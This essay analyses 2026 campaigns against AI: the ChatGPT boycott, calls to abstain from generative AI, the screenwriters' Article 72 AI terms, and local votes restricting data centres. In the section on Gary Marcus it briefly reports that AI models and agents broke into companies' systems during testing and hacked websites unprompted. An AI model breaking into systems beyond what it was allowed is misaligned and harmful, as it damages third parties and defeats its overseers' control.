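Rutger Bregman helped drive the campaign in Europe, according to VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026). In a Guardian article that Alberto quotes, he argued that successful boycotts are "narrow and easy", meaning that they have a clear target and people have good alternatives. He gave the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023 as examples.

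QuitGPT fits this description in some ways. It named one product, and several competing chatbots could do most of the same work. TechRadar objects that leaving ChatGPT is harder than choosing another drink, because people build it into their jobs and private lives, but many people could still switch without much trouble. Claude had recently added a feature for importing a user's saved information from elsewhere, and one in five chatbot users already had more than one chatbot app, according to Alberto.

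The campaign's demands were much broader than its target. Its supporters objected to political donations, ICE's résumé tool and the Pentagon contract, and OpenAI could have settled one complaint without ending the others. Israel's cottage cheese boycotters, by comparison, had a single price at which they would start buying again. Customers also can't check whether the Pentagon keeps to its agreement with OpenAI, because the work is done on classified systems.

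Raffaele Ciriello, who teaches business information systems at the University of Sydney, thinks people who quit ChatGPT have no better alternative. The US military reportedly used Claude during its interventions in Venezuela and Iran. Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for targeting drones, and Microsoft supplies cloud computing to armed forces and intelligence agencies. He objects to xAI and Meta for other reasons, including Grok's use in making sexual abuse material. In his view, cancelling a subscription makes people feel better but leaves these companies' power intact. He wants governments to break up dominant platforms, regulate data collection, and build public alternatives, including open-source AI.

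Ciriello is right that switching to Claude does little for someone who opposes all military AI. Amodei boasted in his statement of how widely the armed forces used Claude and said he wanted them to keep using it. But despite having similar ties, Anthropic gave up Pentagon work over two specific uses, so a customer who cared about those uses had a reason to prefer it.

His argument about lock-in is also weaker for chatbots than for social networks. Leaving Instagram means losing contact with people there, but someone who leaves ChatGPT loses mainly saved conversations, which OpenAI lets users export. Ciriello grants that the Nestlé boycott changed how the company marketed infant formula, but complains that it left the wider food industry as it was. He and Bregman therefore disagree largely about aims. Bregman's method may be enough to change one company's conduct, while the changes Ciriello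 wants need legislation.

### Whether switching slowed AI

For anyone who hoped the boycott would slow AI, the main problem was that most of the measured gains went to Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI to train frontier models. Sensor Tower found that revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 28% on 27 February and by another 25% the next day. By the third quarter, Anthropic's total revenue was about $17 billion, well ahead of OpenAI's, although the two companies calculate revenue differently. Much of that came from coding tools, not from people who had left ChatGPT in protest.

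Such a shift could even make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Moving money from the leader to its closest rival would narrow the gap and give both more reason to hurry, while moving it the other way would widen the gap. It is hard to say which the boycott did, because OpenAI and Anthropic were close competitors in 2026 and revenue is only a rough guide to capability.

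More hopefully, developers may have learned that customers reward restraint. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business and gained a wave of new users in the same week, which makes refusing a little less costly. But those customers were rewarding Anthropic's public position on surveillance and weapons. They had no comparable way to tell whether it tested its models more carefully than OpenAI or was willing to release them later. A developer could win the same customers by refusing the same contract and still train its next model as fast as possible.

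## Calls to stop using generative AI altogether

QuitGPT's supporters had to leave ChatGPT but could keep using other chatbots. Two other appeals in 2026 asked people to give up all generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, music or computer code. About 150 French artists, intellectuals, lawyers and elected officials signed the first in June. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry, published the second in September.

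### Marcus's argument

Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, concludes from developers' own admissions that AI companies are knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained language models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the field because both companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, act as people intend.

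Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026) reports the objection that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and that many researchers put the risk far lower. This barely affects Marcus's argument, because he doesn't expect extinction either. He fears smaller catastrophes, such as AI-generated pathogens, wars started by disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. But because their fears differ, Hubinger's admission is weaker evidence for Marcus than it seems. Hubinger also considers the risk from current models low and worries about later ones, while Marcus thinks current models are already too unreliable for the power people give them. The hacking incidents of 2026 are better evidence for Marcus's view. According to Computertrends, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during testing, and OpenAI's agents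 had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

His next premise is that the industry has no technical remedy. Language models work by probability, so they can give a brilliant answer to one question and a baffling answer to the next. Marcus contrasts them with search engines and route planners, which are deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and have never hacked a website unprompted. He wants developers to stop building untrustworthy systems, or at least stop deploying them, until they can make them reliable. Determinism alone would not make a system reliable, since a deterministic program can make the same mistake every time, although testers would find it more easily.

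Marcus calls for a temporary boycott that people can end once the companies fix their problems. He sets no numerical standard for "reliable," so he leaves open how anyone would know when they have done so.

He also argues that the American government will not act. He testified to the Senate in 2023 and left optimistic, but nothing substantial has reached a vote since. The White House let OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra and made no public comment, although in his view the model is harder to monitor. He therefore calls a boycott a "last but possibly necessary resort".

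Events soon gave him some support. On 14 September Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and intelligent president, and that whoever wins AI wins everything, according to Gândul's *Donald Trump critică liderii AI care cer o pauză în dezvoltare* (2026). Two weeks later he met technology executives and said that the United States could not afford to lose its lead over China, PBS News reported in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). But by October the government had a new AI czar, Jay Clayton, leading a task force, and thezvi called him an excellent choice in *AI #189*.

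Marcus expects people to object that American restraint is pointless while China carries on, and he answers that it is time to make a deal with China. But only governments can make such a deal, and he has just argued that his own government won't act. His argument works only if a boycott would persuade the government to change course. In that case, the lost subscriptions would matter more for their effect on politicians than for the revenue OpenAI loses.

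Marcus seems to see public anger in much the same way. In May he recalled, in *The growing AI backlash*, his prediction that hostility to AI would be a major factor in the 2028 presidential election. He also kept pressing for laws after calling for the boycott. In October he argued that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks were enough, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

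### The French appeal

Le Monde published the French appeal on 18 June. Alexandre Basquin, a Communist senator, started it, and the signatories included the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, the comics artist Enki Bilal and the former culture minister Françoise Nyssen. Clubic's *Près de 150 personnalités appellent au boycott de l'IA générative* (2026) reports that they called on everyone who is not forced to use generative AI to boycott it without waiting for legislators to act.

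A second article, Clubic's *Boycotter l’IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026), says the signatories objected to the use of creative works without consent, damage to the environment, and increasingly insecure work in creative professions. In the appeal, they also expressed fear that heavy use would weaken young people's thinking and make them emotionally dependent on chatbots. A hostile column, Contrepoints' *Quand les gauchistes veulent boycotter l’intelligence artificielle !* (2026), adds that they expected AI to eliminate millions of jobs and objected to data centres taking clean electricity that other industries need. They were gloomier about jobs than Marcus (2026), who wrote in October, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, that the effects on employment had so far been more modest than some people expected.

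Most of these complaints do not depend on who wins the AI race. For example, a French law could help a French novelist get paid for the use of her books whatever happens in China. According to Brasil 247's *Intelectuais franceses denunciam a IA por buscar rebaixar o ser humano* (2026), the appeal did not ask for a ban on AI or an end to research.

Parliament already had a bill on copyright, which Senator Laure Darcos proposed after voluntary talks between AI companies and rights holders failed, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*. Under the bill, if evidence makes it plausible that an AI developer used a protected work, a court would presume that it did unless the developer proves otherwise. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April. The National Assembly failed to reach a vote on 11 June, a week before the boycott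 appeal, and again on 19 November, according to Head Topics' *La proposition de loi Laure Darcos retardée par le lobbying IA* (2026).

In June the obstacle was 110 amendments, most from the party group led by Gabriel Attal, a candidate for president in 2027. An open letter from the cultural industries, Linternaute's *Mistral, c'est la France, la France, c'est Mistral*, contrasts the amendments with Attal's October visit to Mistral, France's leading AI developer, where he praised the company as essential to national sovereignty. In November the deputies ran out of time.

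Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, opposed the bill, citing sovereignty, competitiveness and defence. He argued that a developer could prove it had not used a work only by exposing trade secrets, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*. He proposed a levy on the revenue of every AI provider selling in Europe, including foreign ones, to pay for European culture. The levy would treat Mistral and its American rivals equally, and Mistral would not have to show what it trained on.

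People usually raise the fear of falling behind competitors as an argument against refusing to use AI, but in France it also helped to stall a law. The boycott appeal neither broke the deadlock nor created the pressure for the bill. More than 20,000 people in the arts and media had already signed a separate call for the bill when Boursorama published *Abel Quentin, l'écrivain qui appelle à "défendre l'homme" contre l'IA* in May.

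The idea of refusing spread to other groups. In November several hundred scientists called for a boycott of generative AI in doctoral theses, according to La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l’IA générative* (2026). They complained of standardised work, shaky arguments, and papers that AI had written or reviewed. They addressed their demand to doctoral schools, which can set rules for all their students, so those who gave up AI would not have to compete with students who used it.

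### Why abstaining is harder than switching

In a post quoted in *bregman makes a decent case for boycotting chat gpt*, Rutger Bregman defends the boycott of ChatGPT by pointing out that the Montgomery bus boycott had one target rather than taking on all of American segregation. People who abstain from generative AI altogether have dozens of targets, and no single company can give them what they want.

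They also have trouble avoiding the product. Clubic points out that anyone can decide never to open ChatGPT, but companies now build AI into search engines, office software, customer service, phones and televisions. Someone who reads an AI summary above her search results hasn't chosen to use AI and has no subscription to cancel.

Abstaining is even harder at work, and the French appeal allowed for this by exempting people who have no choice. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). The other 47% used it less often or never, so abstaining is not unusual, though many of these employees may have no use for AI or no access to it, and possibly few of them refuse on principle.

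Abstaining is less common among young people. Al Jazeera's *نباتيو الذكاء الاصطناعي”.. عزلة طوعية أمام موجة كاسحة؟*, summarising a report in Le Monde, states that 89% of French people under 25 have used generative AI, and describes the "AI vegetarians" who refuse to. Siegfried Dubois, a doctoral student in Rennes, used an AI coding assistant for a month in 2024, then gave it up because of its environmental impact, the exploitation of people who label training data, and the taking of intellectual property. Many refusers admit that the tools are impressive, and some accept losing opportunities by going without them.

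Even if many people managed to abstain, businesses and investors could keep paying the developers. About a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), so the other three quarters are potential customers.

Consumer use kept growing after both appeals. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) reported. ChatGPT had twice as many paying customers in November as in March. OpenAI's revenue stalled that autumn, but apparently because of a disappointing model rather than the appeals. Any abstainers were too few to stop the growth, though use might have grown faster without the appeals.

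### How long a loss of revenue lasts

Anthropic's results show how quickly a growing company could replace lost customers. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) cites the company's securities filing, which reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 47% more than in the second. A boycott that suddenly removed 10% of that, or $1.7 billion a quarter, would be enormous, equal to the spending of 28 million people who each pay $20 a month.

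If revenue then kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would return to its old level after *t* quarters, where

0.9 × 1.47ᵗ = 1.

This gives *t* = ln(1/0.9)/ln(1.47), or about 0.27 quarters. The company would make good the loss in about three and a half weeks.

However, Anthropic would have grown during those weeks anyway. Its revenue would stay 10% below the path it would otherwise have followed, which puts it about three and a half weeks behind. That is a short delay, though it could still matter to someone who wants more time for safety research.

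The calculation also assumes that the boycott doesn't change the growth rate. But it may slow growth if people who quit persuade others not to start, or if employers delay purchases because their staff object. The next table shows what would happen if growth also fell, using invented rates for the second and third rows.

| Quarterly growth after the boycott | Weeks to regain the old level | Revenue after a year, compared with no boycott |
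|---|---|---|
| 47% | 3.6 | 10% lower |
| 37% | 4.4 | 32% lower |
| 20% | 7.5 | 60% lower |

After a year, a fall in quarterly growth from 47% to 37% does the company more harm than the original loss of customers. A campaign that discourages new customers may therefore achieve more than one that persuades the same number of existing customers to leave. A boycott's effect also lasts longer when growth is slower. Anthropic's growth had already slowed from about 144% in the second quarter, and if it slowed to 15%, the company would need almost ten weeks to recover from a 10% loss.

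A boycott would cost Anthropic less than the lost revenue, because with fewer customers the company could let some of its short-term computing contracts lapse. Anthropic mainly blamed these expensive contracts for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. But it has also committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and slower growth would make those commitments much harder to meet.

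Investors might react before any of this showed up in the accounts. On 14 September, after Amodei and other industry leaders had called for slower development, shares in several companies that supply or finance AI fell by 5% to 10%, Gândul reports. They included the chipmakers SK Hynix and Samsung, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI. Investors were responding to the prospect of a slowdown, although no customer had cancelled anything. A boycott could have a similar effect if it convinced them that sales would disappoint for years, but probably not if the company could recover the lost revenue within a month.

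### Whether disapproval reduces use

A boycott could lower growth if it became a collective norm to think less of people who use AI. Some people already do. CNA's *Gen Z is pushing back against AI* describes students booing speakers who praised AI at several American graduation ceremonies. When the fashion house Gucci posted an AI-made picture to promote a collection, angry commenters told it to use real models, and one promised never to buy from the brand again, according to Lenta.ru's *В сети объявили бойкот Gucci из-за применения ИИ в рекламе* (2026).

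Gucci had labelled the picture as AI-made. If it hadn't, it might have escaped the criticism, so disapproval gives companies and people a reason to hide their use of AI as well as a reason to stop using it.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied the penalty in the workplace in four experiments with 4,439 participants. In one, people imagined using either an AI tool or a conventional one for their job. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell their managers and colleagues about it. Their expectations were largely correct, since participants in another experiment judged employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who had help from another source or none.

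In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers at a technology company to review a piece of code. Everyone saw the same code, but reviewers who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was 13% for women and 6% for men. A 9% lower rating could matter when colleagues compete for promotion, but someone who saves several hours a week by using AI may accept that.

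Unlike those two experiments, the one in Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) measured whether people use AI less because of the penalty. Almog hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and offered them a chance at more work if an evaluator rated them well. Workers followed the AI less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, even though this made their work less accurate.

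Disapproval can therefore reduce AI use, at least when others can see it happening. But the same result suggests that people will go back to AI when nobody is watching, and much office work is done in private. Secret use doesn't help anyone who hopes to slow AI, because the developer earns as much from it as from open use.

The norm may also weaken as more people use AI. In a hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, managers who didn't use AI were less likely to choose candidates who did, while managers who frequently used it preferred such candidates. If real employers behave the same way, fewer of them will disapprove of AI use as more of them start using it. Disapproval could limit adoption at first, but once enough people use AI, abstainers would face the social penalty instead.

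### Refusal as a political signal

The best defense of abstention is that it can help bring about a common rule even if it never reduces a developer's revenue. Giving up a useful tool for a year is a much greater sacrifice than signing a petition, so it is better evidence to legislators that a voter cares about the issue. Abstainers also have less to lose from restrictions. If most firms and schools come to depend on generative AI, a government that wants to pause it will have to disrupt them all, whereas today about three-quarters of American businesses don't use it. In the same way, American shoppers probably made later rules on CFCs easier to adopt by rejecting aerosol sprays.

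The novelist Abel Quentin, one of the French signatories, says in an interview published by Boursorama that governments are only now starting to regulate social media, some 15 years after its rise. He asks whether generative AI will also have to harm a generation before they act. He boycotts generative AI because he thinks nobody can separate the individual benefits of using AI from its effects on everyone. He doesn't expect a mass revolt, though, and proposes protecting some areas of life from generative AI, for example by labelling books and films that are entirely human work.

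When celebrities call for a boycott, they can also send the wrong signal, because if use keeps rising, a legislator may conclude that the public is happy with AI. The French signatories tried to preempt this conclusion by describing the public's attitude as adoption mixed with repulsion. That attitude is coherent in a collective action problem, where a translator may use AI because her competitors do and still vote for a rule that limits everyone's use. But she can then express her view without giving up AI. The 20,000 people who supported the French copyright bill did not have to give up anything to do so.

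Legislators also can't tell an abstainer from someone who has no interest in AI unless the abstainer speaks up. Laura Operti, a French musician, spoke up after discovering that a job she had accepted involved playing AI-generated music. She refused to play it and founded a group called IA Réveillons-nous ("AI, let's wake up"). At a press conference in Paris on 4 December 2026, the group called for a citizens' convention on AI (La Brèche, 2026). It has also petitioned for one to the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, which advises the French government and parliament. Whoever hired Operti could presumably have found another musician, but she now presents her refusal as testimony and says she felt a duty to tell people what had happened to her.

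## Refusal enforced by contract or by vote

People who merely disapprove of AI have to hope that others will go along with them, but a union or a town government can enforce its terms. An employer can usually replace one musician who turns down a job. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike together in 2023, and the contract they won binds all the major studios, as well as writers who opposed the strike or entered the trade later. In November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns restricted data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Those restrictions apply to every company that wants to build in the town and to residents who voted against them.

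### The writers' strike and its AI terms

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers. It bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the studios as a group. The Guild's 2023 strike lasted 148 days. Streaming pay and staffing were also at issue, but AI grew from a lesser demand into the writers' rallying cry, according to Fortune (2023). John Rogers, who co-chairs the Guild's AI committee, recalls in its magazine, Written By, that the studios at first refused even to negotiate over AI protections.

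The writers wanted limits on how studios could use AI to reduce their pay and credit, but did not demand that Hollywood give it up. They got those limits in Article 72 of the agreement, which WGA (2023) published in full. The article starts from the premise that AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer". AI-generated text is therefore not "literary material", the contract's term for what studios pay writers to produce.

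A studio may still give a writer an AI-generated draft to rework, but it has to tell the writer that AI produced the draft and pay as if the writer had started from nothing. The draft can't reduce the writer's screen credit either. Credit also affects residuals, the payments writers receive when a studio reuses their work, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023).

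Studios can't require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, but they can require them to use one that checks for plagiarism. Writers may use generative AI only if the studio consents and they follow its policies. Anything they write this way still counts as their literary material, so a writer who finishes sooner with AI's help keeps the full fee.

The studios also agreed to meet the Guild twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use and plan to use AI. These meetings can be confidential, and Article 72 does not require studios to tell audiences anything.

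### Why no studio gains by going first

Suppose a writer charges $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite (both figures are invented). Without Article 72, a studio could generate its first drafts with AI, hire writers only to rewrite them, and save $60,000 a script. Studios that kept paying for original screenplays would have higher costs, and so a reason to copy the first studio, even if they all thought that people wrote better first drafts. AI developers face the same trap in the payoff table.

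Under Article 72, the studio pays $100,000 whether AI or a person wrote the first draft, so using AI for the draft doesn't save it money. In the agreement's worked example, a studio gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite, and owes A the minimum fee for a full screenplay plus the supplement for a writer who receives no material to work from. If the studio later hires Writer B to rewrite A's version, it can pay B the lower rewrite fee, because B is working from a script by a person.

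If the Guild had won these terms from only one studio, that studio would have paid $60,000 more per script than rivals that used AI drafts, so it would have had good reason to refuse. Because the AMPTP bargained for all the major studios, none had to accept the limits before its rivals did. The contract therefore works like a regulation, applying the same limits to every studio it covers. The 2026 version (WGA 2026) lists about 300 companies, including units of Disney, Warner Bros., Paramount, Sony, Universal, Amazon and Apple.

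Article 72 covers only AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited, so a studio could have put an AI-generated story online and then hired a writer to adapt it at a lower rate. The studios agreed not to publish AI text for that purpose.

The contract stops studios from saving on fees by using AI, but they can still save time, and a studio may value getting a first draft in minutes even if it pays the writer's full fee. Article 72 also doesn't forbid a studio from filming an AI-generated script without hiring a writer, so the fee rule protects writers only as long as studios need them to work on AI scripts. Copyright gives studios some reason to keep people involved, and Article 72 lets studios reject any use of AI that might weaken their rights in a script.

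### What the 2026 negotiations added

The next round was much calmer. The two sides reached a tentative deal in April 2026 after roughly three weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. The deal kept all the AI terms from 2023 and added that a studio must notify the Guild in writing if it sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial AI system on writers' scripts. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

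This provides a right to notice and discussion but no right to refuse. It applies only when the licensee is unaffiliated with the studio and is training a system for public use. A studio that trained a model on its own scripts for internal use would not have to give this notice.

Writers had priorities besides AI in 2026. The Guild's summary of the deal, WGA (2026), describes their health fund as a key focus and projects at least $321 million in additional contributions. Unions negotiate all their terms together, so stronger AI terms might have meant giving up something else. The new agreement also has to last until May 2030, which is a long time given that ChatGPT had been public for only ten months when the writers won their first AI terms.

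Actors and directors negotiated separate terms. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) explains that a producer who wants an AI-generated performer in a role that a person would otherwise play must now bargain with the actors' union. The directors' agreement gives them more authority over AI-generated footage and requires employers to pay for a programme to help directors adapt to the technology.

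### Breaches, and work outside the contract

The Guild has met every major studio individually. According to Written By, the Guild had seen no evidence that studios were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI drafts. This is some evidence of compliance, since the Guild has strong reason to look for breaches, but it relies heavily on what studios disclose and writers report.

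Writers may be more likely than studios to break the rules. Dara Resnik, whose credits include *Jane the Virgin*, wrote in 2026 that AI use was pervasive and that most people were scared to admit it. She told the Los Angeles Times for *Hollywood warned young screenwriters about AI* (2026) that she doesn't use AI on work she is hired to write. Anyone who uses it on such work without the studio's consent is breaking the contract, and neither the studio nor the Guild would easily find out.

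Roush (2025) reported in *Politico/E&E News journalists win AI arbitration case* that an arbitrator found Politico had breached a similar clause in its union contract by launching two AI products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. One of them produced live summaries of the Democratic convention in August 2024. The clause was enforceable, but the union announced its victory in December 2025, more than a year after the convention.

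Studios outside the contract don't have to follow any of these rules. The fastest-growing ones make microdramas, which are phone serials with episodes of two minutes or less. Daily Maverick's *Microdramas boom in a shrinking Hollywood as studios chase a TikTok audience* (2026) reports that one such company makes a whole series for $100,000 to $300,000, while a single sitcom episode costs $2 million to $4 million. Most microdramas are non-union, and some producers now make them entirely with AI. In India this can cut costs by 25% to 50%, according to Mint's *As the microdrama boom grows, AI-native productions are driving a shift*.

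This could be replacement, with work moving from studios that signed the contract to companies that didn't, but the growth of microdramas does not show that anyone left the major studios to escape Article 72. Microdramas began in China, and they are popular because they suit phones and cost little to make. They are also still a small business, with expected American revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026, about 1% the size of the traditional television business.

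The unions have begun to move into microdramas. In November 2026 the 27 writers at DramaWave, a Chinese microdrama company, joined the Writers Guild and planned to bargain for AI guardrails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood’s microdrama boom reaches a milestone as Writers Guild welcomes full-time staff* (2026). The actors' union has approved dozens of microdramas under a special agreement, but TheWrap's *How SAG-AFTRA Is Dragging Hollywood Into the Vertical Microdrama Boom* notes that companies make hundreds a year. One production company had made hundreds of vertical series, three of them union projects.

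### What voters restricted on 3 November

CNBC and the election website Ballotpedia counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in 40 of them, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Ohio had 21 of the 41. Other trackers counted as many as 45 measures in all.

In the 2026 midterms, voters in at least six places banned data centres, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The bans in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, won 76% and 77% of the vote, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported. One Kansas measure bans, for ten years, centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Some of the successful measures neither banned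 data centres nor halted their construction, although Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes them all that way.

Many other measures are narrower. Some impose a pause, such as one of 180 days, while others require voter approval for new projects or only advise officials to act. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that the most common approach was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts.

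A typical cap of 25 megawatts would exclude the data centres that frontier developers want most. In August OpenAI said it had secured 8 gigawatts of capacity at a planned campus in Ohio, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*. That is 320 times the cap. A town with this limit can still allow a small data centre for ordinary business computing, but it has in effect banned a large one for training AI.

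Voters' main objections to data centres were higher utility bills, heavy water use and air pollution. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door, according to a Capital B report republished by Mother Jones. In an Ohio Northern University poll, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities. Worries about electricity bills and the grid were about equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming areas, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

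Some voters may have been worried about AI itself. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll asked about the two together, so it can't show how many people cared about each.

The difference matters because a developer can meet many of the local objections and still build. Amy Acton, who won the election for governor of Ohio, supports a "conditional moratorium" that would require companies to pay all their utility costs and employ union labour. A company that accepted those terms could train whatever models it liked.

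Voting against a data centre requires less sacrifice than giving up AI. A resident who uses ChatGPT every day can vote for a ban without cancelling anything, and if it passes she doesn't have to worry that her neighbours will ignore it. This makes it easier to win a majority, but it also makes the result weak evidence of whether people want less AI or only want the buildings somewhere else.

### Why Harwood voted the other way

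The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 900 people, where residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. TecnoAndroid's *Data center, il paesino di Harwood vota contro più controlli* explains that the measure concerned future projects, not the $3 billion data centre that Applied Digital was already building there, and that the mayor considered its wording confusing and its cost too high for such a small place.

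Fear of losing the existing project still played a part. The Straits Times' *US midterms* quotes a councilman who worried that the measure might lead Applied Digital to separate its site from the town, and that the town would then lose the tax revenue.

According to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*, the mayor welcomed the data centre because he believed it would have been built in the area anyway, as the neighbouring city of Fargo was competing for it. He reasoned that Harwood might as well take the benefits, which include about $1.65 million a year in property tax, six times what the town collected in 2024. In August 2025 Fargo tried to annex land that included the site, but it gave up that December.

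A little arithmetic shows when this argument holds. Suppose that a data centre anywhere in the area would do Harwood *H* dollars of harm a year, and that refusing it has a probability *q* of keeping it out of the area altogether. Refusing then prevents an expected harm of *qH* but gives up $1.65 million in tax, so the town does better by refusing only if

*qH* > $1.65 million.

If refusal were certain to keep the data centre away, any harm above $1.65 million a year would justify it. If there were a nine in ten chance that Fargo would take the project, *q* would be 0.1 and the harm would have to exceed $16.5 million a year. A state rule that covered both places would raise *q*, so more projects would be worth refusing. Askell and colleagues warn that governments may compete to attract AI companies, and the same applies to neighbouring towns.

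The calculation assumes that a data centre in Fargo would harm Harwood as much as one in Harwood. That may be roughly true of electricity prices, but noise and the loss of farmland are local. A town that is mainly concerned about those effects has good reason to refuse even if its neighbour accepts.

### Whether developers build elsewhere

TecnoAndroid reports that local resistance has led to the cancellation of more than $260 billion in projects, though the origin of the figure is unclear. If the figure is right, opponents have had a large effect on particular projects, but not necessarily on overall capacity, because developers may build similar projects elsewhere. The figure doesn't separate projects that were replaced in this way from those that were not.

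Analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expected the November votes to lead to tighter oversight rather than broad bans, and thought projects might shift to other states. They noted that slower construction does not necessarily mean weaker demand for AI computing. AI developers can move more easily than CFC makers could, who had to sell mainly to customers near their plants. A developer can train a model in one state and serve customers in another.

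State law often protects a developer that already has its approvals, according to National Law Review, so many of the new rules will also mostly affect projects at an earlier stage. Any effect on AI will therefore come later. OpenAI's Ohio campus, for instance, is due to open in stages from 2028, and a campus that voters blocked today would probably not have been used to train AI for a year or more.

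The effect on total computing depends on how much capacity opponents block, how much of it developers replace, and how long that takes. Suppose, for illustration, that towns block 10% of the country's planned capacity, and developers build four-fifths of it elsewhere a year late. In that case, 2% of the planned capacity is never built and 8% is delayed by a year. If every other town refused too, none of the 10% would be built.

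The companies won't share that loss equally. National Law Review cites early market commentary that operating data centres and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because they face less new competition. Local bans could therefore help a frontier developer that has already secured its computing power and hurt one that still needs it. In the race models, a wider lead can make the leader more careful, but the voters could not choose which developer would benefit.

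### Binding companies or binding places

The writers' contract binds only the companies that signed it. Warner Bros. can't escape Article 72 by moving a production to another state, but a company that never signed can still make an AI-written series. The data-centre measures apply to every company, but only in particular places. No company can build a data centre in Urbana, but one that wants to can try the next town.

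A wider rule would help in both cases. The Guild needs to sign up more companies, as it did with DramaWave, and opponents of data centres need rules that cover more territory, ideally a whole state, so that developers can't play one town off against another.

Enforcement also differs. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, regulators stopped enforcing the rules when they had nothing to gain from it. A writer who receives a rewrite fee for reworking an AI draft, however, has personally lost money and so has good reason to complain. But violations are hard to detect, because an AI draft can look like any other script and the writer depends on the studio to disclose where it came from.

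By contrast, nobody can secretly build and run a 280-megawatt data centre complex like the one in Harwood, and a town can withhold the permits it needs. But local officials may want the tax revenue more than their voters do, and developers may claim in court that state law protects their projects. A measure that only voters can repeal keeps officials from undoing it, but doesn't resolve those legal claims.

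### Whether either slowed frontier development

The writers wanted to protect their pay and credit, and most of the voters' stated complaints were about the local effects of data centres. Neither group set out to slow frontier AI.

The writers' contract almost certainly had no effect on the pace of development. Scriptwriting is a tiny market for AI companies. If 10,000 screenwriters each cancelled a $20-a-month subscription for a year, developers would lose $2.4 million, and the contract doesn't require writers to cancel anything. Use of AI elsewhere in Hollywood has continued to grow. According to the Los Angeles Times, Netflix reported that roughly 300 of its programmes had used generative AI in production in 2026. The new clause on training data could give writers a financial interest in licensing their scripts to AI companies, if the Guild negotiates a share for them.

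The writers' contract shows that competitors can accept a common limit on AI without a new law, and that the limit can work by making a practice unprofitable instead of banning it. But the writers had leverage over the studios that the public lacks over OpenAI or Anthropic. Studios could not easily make new programmes without them, and the writers were organised well enough to stop work for 148 days.

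The data-centre votes are more directly connected to frontier development, because developers need enormous amounts of computing to train their models. But the votes had probably not slowed it by early December, because they were only a month old, many of the measures exempted approved projects, and developers could still build in most of the country. More votes were scheduled for 1 December in Arkansas and 15 December in North Dakota.

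A statewide halt would be a much more serious obstacle. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres until the state regulates them more thoroughly. Free Press Journal cites a GLJ Research estimate that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030. If a moratorium delayed all of that capacity by a year, developers would certainly try to replace some of it, but they would find it much harder to replace a quarter of the national total than to move a single project from Harwood to Fargo.

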